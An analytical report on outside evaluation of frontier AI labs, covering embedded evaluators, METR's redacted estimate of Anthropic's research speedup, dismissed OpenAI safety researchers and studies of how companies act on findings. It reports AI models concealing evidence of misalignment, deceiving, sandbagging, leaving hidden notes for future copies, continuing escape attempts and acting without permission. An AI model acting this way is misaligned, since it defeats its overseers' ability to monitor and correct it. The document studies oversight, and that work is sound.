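This resembles the Claims, Arguments and Evidence method that the 2020 report suggested. One counterexample would refute the third claim, and there may already be candidates. By June, OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. Whether those incidents count as counterexamples will depend on how Apollo defines subversion, so the definition deserves as much scrutiny as the result.

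Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks evaluators risk verifying claims too soon. She argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to prove or disprove and don't cover all the important questions. She would prefer investigations that start from hypotheses about what might be going wrong and look for many kinds of evidence. METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in was closer to this, because it began with a real incident.

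Her criticism applies less to Apollo's four claims, which are specific enough to be shown false. But an evaluator who spends four months on them could assess them carefully and still miss a more serious problem that isn't on the list. OpenAI's agreement lets Apollo report the questions it could not assess, so it can at least warn readers about known gaps.

Access and freedom also don't guarantee good work. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Hugging Face was itself in early talks to evaluate Anthropic's models. Embedded work is especially hard to repeat, because another researcher usually can't interview the same employees or query the same internal database.

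Embedded access has nonetheless produced results that access through an interface could not. METR reported that in 2026 outside testers spent three weeks each at Anthropic and OpenAI and found weaknesses in both companies' internal monitoring.

### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR's November report strained the new arrangements the most. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Their work amounted to about two and a half full-time people, or 28 person-weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

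METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's contribution.

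Most of the public evidence came from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index of models' general capabilities. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

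A reader with only those figures could believe that progress had barely accelerated or had nearly tripled. METR used private evidence to help narrow the range, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents.

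Anthropic has a serious argument against publishing a full account of what makes AI research faster. The account would help anyone trying to speed up that research, which could increase the risk METR was studying. Two months earlier, Amodei had asked the industry to slow down. Anthropic's reason also falls within the letter's exceptions for intellectual property and perhaps public safety.

METR acknowledged, however, that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's quite knew how to combine it. This makes the redactions a bigger problem, because readers must trust METR's judgement as well as its reading of the documents. If a hidden document simply stated that progress had doubled, they would only need to trust that METR had read it correctly.

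Cotra had drawn this distinction six weeks before the report came out. She accepts that outside scientists must usually trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't have to trust an evaluator's answers to difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence lets others tell good evaluators from lenient ones. It also helps companies learn safety methods from each other, which is hard to do privately for legal and social reasons. She considers METR's Hugging Face report a fairly good example, although METR published neither its prompts nor its code.

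The November report didn't meet that standard, and METR could not have met it alone. A rule that removes information useful to competitors may also bias the published evidence. The strongest evidence of acceleration could well be a technique that works, which Anthropic would want to hide, while a failed technique might be safer to reveal. This could make Anthropic look slower than it is, even if nobody intended it. METR is free to state its conclusion, which provides some protection, but readers can't check how large the bias is.

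In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) complained that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. The article also contains the best argument for having METR inside the company. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two.

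METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Anthropic's public wording, "less than two", was literally correct, but nobody outside could have known how close the figure was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Its contract let Anthropic redact any non-public information, so Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing METR to publish this.

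METR agreed in a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This is another finding that Anthropic might not have wanted published.

The conclusions reached many more people than the caveats. AP (2026) reported on the day of publication that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, and described METR as an independent monitoring group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted the redactions but wrote that many people had come to expect faster progress because of the report. Those people were relying partly on METR's reputation. (RSI is recursive self-improvement,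 in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Relying on an auditor's verdict in this way is close to what Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020. It works best when the question has a fairly clear answer, such as whether a company trained a model to hide its reasoning. For a question as uncertain as the pace of research, it would help if a second evaluator read the same private evidence and made its own estimate before seeing METR's. Anthropic would not have to reveal anything more to the public, and readers would learn how much the estimate depended on the evaluator.

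### Staff who talk to evaluators

Embedded evaluators need employees to tell them where to look. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their dispute with the company was partly about communication with outsiders.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) also quotes the company citing a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI did not publicly say what information was involved.

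The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

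Outsiders can't settle this from the public record. A company may have a legitimate case against an employee who passes secrets to an evaluator, even if talking to the evaluator is part of the job. It may also use a broad secrecy rule to punish an employee for helping the evaluator too much. OpenAI could hardly publish the information it accused the researchers of mishandling, but it could let an independent person examine the case and report on whether the rules were clear.

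The effect on other employees depends only partly on who was right. The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about their dismissals, both internal and public, had already discouraged people from speaking freely about safety. An employee who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong, if anything, can't tell which conversations with METR are safe, so the obvious response is to say as little as possible.

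The five conditions in the September letter don't fully deal with this. They protect evaluators from retaliation and call for candid private conversations with staff, but contain no explicit protection for the staff. Companies could partly fix this by giving employees written permission to answer an evaluator's questions within the agreed scope, and by making the evaluator responsible for not publishing secrets.

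Apollo's interview rule requires OpenAI to attest to an employee's statement, which prevents Apollo from publishing gossip or an honest mistake as fact. But if only five people know about an incident, OpenAI can tell from a request to confirm it that one of them has talked. Apollo can avoid this by finding the same information in a document, which will be easier if the information is in a training record than if a manager told staff in conversation to ignore a warning.

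### Who can end the arrangement

Anthropic and OpenAI both admitted evaluators voluntarily, and they can choose whom to admit next. Even without a veto, they can discourage criticism if an evaluator expects to lose access after a harsh report. Apollo's agreement runs for only four months, so OpenAI could decline to renew it without giving a reason. METR agreed to new work at OpenAI five weeks after the dismissals became public, which suggests that neither side wanted to end the relationship, though METR had more to lose by refusing than most contractors would.

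The letter's proposals would make it harder for a company to punish an evaluator by dropping it. If several evaluators work at a company, the others can report that one has left, and secure funding lets that evaluator keep its staff. But having several evaluators could also make it easier to replace a strict one, unless each contract requires the company to announce and explain any early termination. In METR's pilot, companies could instead leave without announcing it. METR tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026, and would again need every company's consent.

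## Whether outside findings changed what companies did

The second of the seven requests was for developers to fix what red-teamers find. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse prompts that its outside experts had written, and it reworked GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI broke them. But OpenAI chose to publicise both fixes, so they don't show how often companies act on outside findings.

### The Belfer Center's count

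Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on black-box access, and three co-authors tried to measure whether outside findings changed what companies did. Their Belfer Center paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

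The researchers kept only findings that were adverse and empirical, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Of the 211 findings that remained, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. Using these frameworks makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a finding as irrelevant, but it probably excludes many findings about harms such as bias.

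A measure such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access counted as a response only if it was specific and proportionate, and if the company publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Of the 179 findings, 154 (86%) had no such response. Governments did little better, since the researchers could document policymakers taking up only 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

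A company that fixed a flaw without crediting the tester counts as not having responded, so this doesn't show that companies ignored 86% of serious findings. If companies quietly dealt with at least 65 of the 154 findings counted as having no response, they acted on more than half of the 179. That's possible, particularly for jailbreaks, which may stop working when a company retrains its model for other reasons. The Belfer Center study concludes only that there is "limited public evidence" of consistent responses.

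The 86% also combines very different kinds of testing. A company that has agreed to a test probably takes the results more seriously than an academic paper about its public chatbot. Companies had at most a few months to respond to the newest findings. Someone also had to judge what a proportionate response would be. Casper is not a neutral observer, since he has argued for stronger outside scrutiny for years and signed the September letter on embedded evaluators, but setting the criteria in advance reduced the risk of bias.

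### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Apollo, an outside tester, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had hired Apollo to look for sabotage and deception in the snapshot because its own tests might have blind spots. Anthropic published Apollo's summary in the model's system card.

Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some runs the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also underperform on purpose when it encountered information that a high score would get it withdrawn. Apollo thought the attempts to undermine the developers would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But because it deceived so often when deception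 was useful, Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Anthropic's staff had already seen similar behaviour. They thought it occurred mainly because the snapshot followed harmful system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model at the start of a conversation. Most of Apollo's scenarios used a system prompt telling the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a typical one. Anthropic also said that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk uncertain. It still called the increase over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, "highly concerning".

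While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this fully explained the problem, and it needed several different changes to training to address it. In one of Anthropic's own tests, system prompts told the model to deceive users, for example by helping to sell sham medical products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the final model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

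Anthropic released the repaired model on 22 May 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported Apollo's advice two days later. Anthropic did not release the snapshot that Apollo had tested, so it did not simply ignore the advice. But it had no Apollo test results for the final model, and judged from similar scenarios that it behaved roughly like other models already in use.

Much of Anthropic's evidence came from an automated audit in which an AI agent played the user. A classifier flagged only five of the final model's 414 transcripts as possibly showing that the model had recognised the situation as artificial. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, but this rate was far lower than the one Apollo found in 2026. The bigger weakness is that Anthropic checked its fix with its own scenarios, after hiring Apollo because it worried about its own blind spots. Anthropic also accepted that obedience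 to system prompts did not explain all of Apollo's results, and only rerunning Apollo's tests could have shown how much of the other behaviour remained.

A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" not to bring Apollo back for the final tests. The commenter thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable steps against them. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* calls Apollo "the external auditors", but an auditor as the 2020 report uses the term would have told the public whether Anthropic's claim about the final model was accurate.

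It is unclear how much effect Apollo's work had, because Anthropic might have made the same repairs after seeing its own results. Anthropic did not say in its reply whether employees had been using the snapshot, although half of Apollo's advice was about internal use.

Anthropic also disclosed that once Claude Opus 4 believed it had started a workable escape from Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue the attempt. Anthropic's own testers found this, but the company added training against it only very late, so the behaviour was still largely present at release. Anthropic was not very worried because the model rarely started such an attempt and the company thought its security would stop a real one.

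### Stopping or delaying a release

There is no documented case of an outside tester stopping the release of a frontier model. The closest is probably the limited first release of DALL·E 2 in 2022, which outside testers had suggested.

Companies have stopped or delayed releases because of their own tests. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done, continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted OpenAI as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company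 then shifted to improving the safety of later models.

Anthropic delayed a model in November, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The company had found that its misuse classifiers, which are meant to catch dangerous requests, were not good enough for a more capable model. It gave its researchers six more weeks to improve the safeguards and limited employees' use of the model in the meantime. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

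Google also withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public at the end of September, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It is unclear whether outside testers influenced that decision.

The US government has intervened more forcefully than any tester. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos system with added safeguards, within days of its public release. The order, an export-control directive, cited national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and was approving access customer by customer. Results from the government's testing centre may have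 contributed to these decisions, but there is no public evidence that they did.

The table separates the outcomes for the main findings.

| Finding | Who made it | Flaw fixed | Safeguard added | Release delayed | Only disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheming by an early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo and Anthropic | Largely, by Anthropic's account | None reported | None reported | No |
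| Claude Opus 4 continuing escape attempts, 2025 | Anthropic | Mostly not | Anthropic relied on existing security | None reported | Largely |
| Universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, 2026 | UK AISI | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Yes, in the final configuration | None reported | No |
| Deception by GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI | Not in that model | None reported | Cancelled | No |
| Inadequate misuse classifiers, 2026 | Anthropic | In progress | In progress | Six weeks or more | No |

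Apollo and UK AISI both found serious problems, and in both cases the company reported a fix that the tester had not checked before release. The delays followed internal findings, but this doesn't necessarily mean that companies take outsiders less seriously. Apollo tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic had time to retrain the model before launch.

The decisions to hold models back were also voluntary. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI still held models back a few months later, but the weaker pledges left each company free to decide differently next time. CyberScoop reports that Amodei suggested a law letting the government's testing centre decide when to pause training.

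### How the companies compare

A company that lets few outsiders examine its models will have few outside findings to respond to. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes the *AI Safety Index* about twice a year. The index compares nine developers on 37 indicators, three of which concern external testing: whether independent reviewers examine the company's safety evaluations, whether outsiders test models before release, and whether the company pays bounties for reported flaws.

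Seven experts graded each company's "risk assessment" as a whole, with no separate grade for these three indicators. The category also includes three indicators for internal testing, and each expert chose how much weight to give the evidence.

| Company | Risk assessment, summer 2026 | Overall | Answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | Yes |
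| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | D- | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | No |
| Z.ai | F | D- | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

OpenAI narrowly led on risk assessment, partly because it worked with a varied group of outside testers. The survey included six questions on external testing before release, so some of the lowest grades may be partly due to companies refusing to answer. A company with a low grade may still give outsiders access. Meta, for example, was one of the four companies in METR's pilot on internal agents.

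The index is a better guide to whether testing happens than to whether it changes anything. For the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded who the testers were, what they examined and how free they were to publish, and a company could score well on all of this without fixing any flaws. One entry lists nine outside groups, whose work ranged from biological risk to strategic sabotage. Some of them could publish after a company review that might involve redactions, while the company summarised other findings itself.

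Elsewhere in the index, the panel found nothing connecting dangerous test results at xAI to decisions about releasing a model. It was also unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment without the agreement of senior executives. These are serious gaps because even a good outside tester needs someone inside the company who can act on what the tests find.

Chinese developers publish very little safety testing of any kind. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

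The count covers both internal and external tests, so the share with published external testing is at most 3.6%. But the companies may have tested models privately, and counting every release since 2021 probably makes them look worse than counting only their most capable models would. Outsiders have tested some models anyway, including METR's tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025. If outsiders find a flaw in a downloadable model, the developer can fix the next version but can't recall the copies people already have.

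### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders can judge a company's response only if they know what a tester found and what the company did about it. Companies have a lot of control over both. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that the company sets the terms whether it pays for an evaluator's work or only invites the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues warn that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding.

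Some of this evidence makes companies look better than they are, because a company has much more reason to announce a flaw it has fixed than one it has decided not to fix. If a tester finds an unfixed flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, the public may never hear of it. The Belfer Center's researchers counted findings in published reports, so they would have missed such flaws too. The true share of findings that got no response could therefore be higher than 86%.

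Other gaps in the record make companies look worse than they are. A company might fix a flaw but not mention the tester because its own staff had found the same thing, or because describing the fix would help attackers. It might also postpone a launch on a tester's advice before the public knew the model existed. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is public only because the company chose to discuss it. The lack of a documented case is therefore decent evidence that outsiders rarely stop releases, but not that they never have.

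Outside testing could change what a company does even when the tester finds nothing. Engineers who expect UK AISI to attack a safeguard have a reason to attack it harder themselves first. Any problems this led them to fix would appear in the record as internal findings, if they appeared at all.

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. They would also make the responses easier to count, because a company would have to answer each finding even if it did nothing about it. In August, the European Commission asked what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and the answers could provide some of this information if the Commission publishes them.

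Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies must test models both before and after adding safeguards. Readers need the earlier results to judge how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed, and the later ones to judge whether the safeguards worked. For Claude Opus 4, Apollo's results on both the early snapshot and the final model would have removed most of the doubt about the fix. A company could publish the two failure rates without the prompts, so the need to keep effective attacks secret is a weak excuse for publishing neither.
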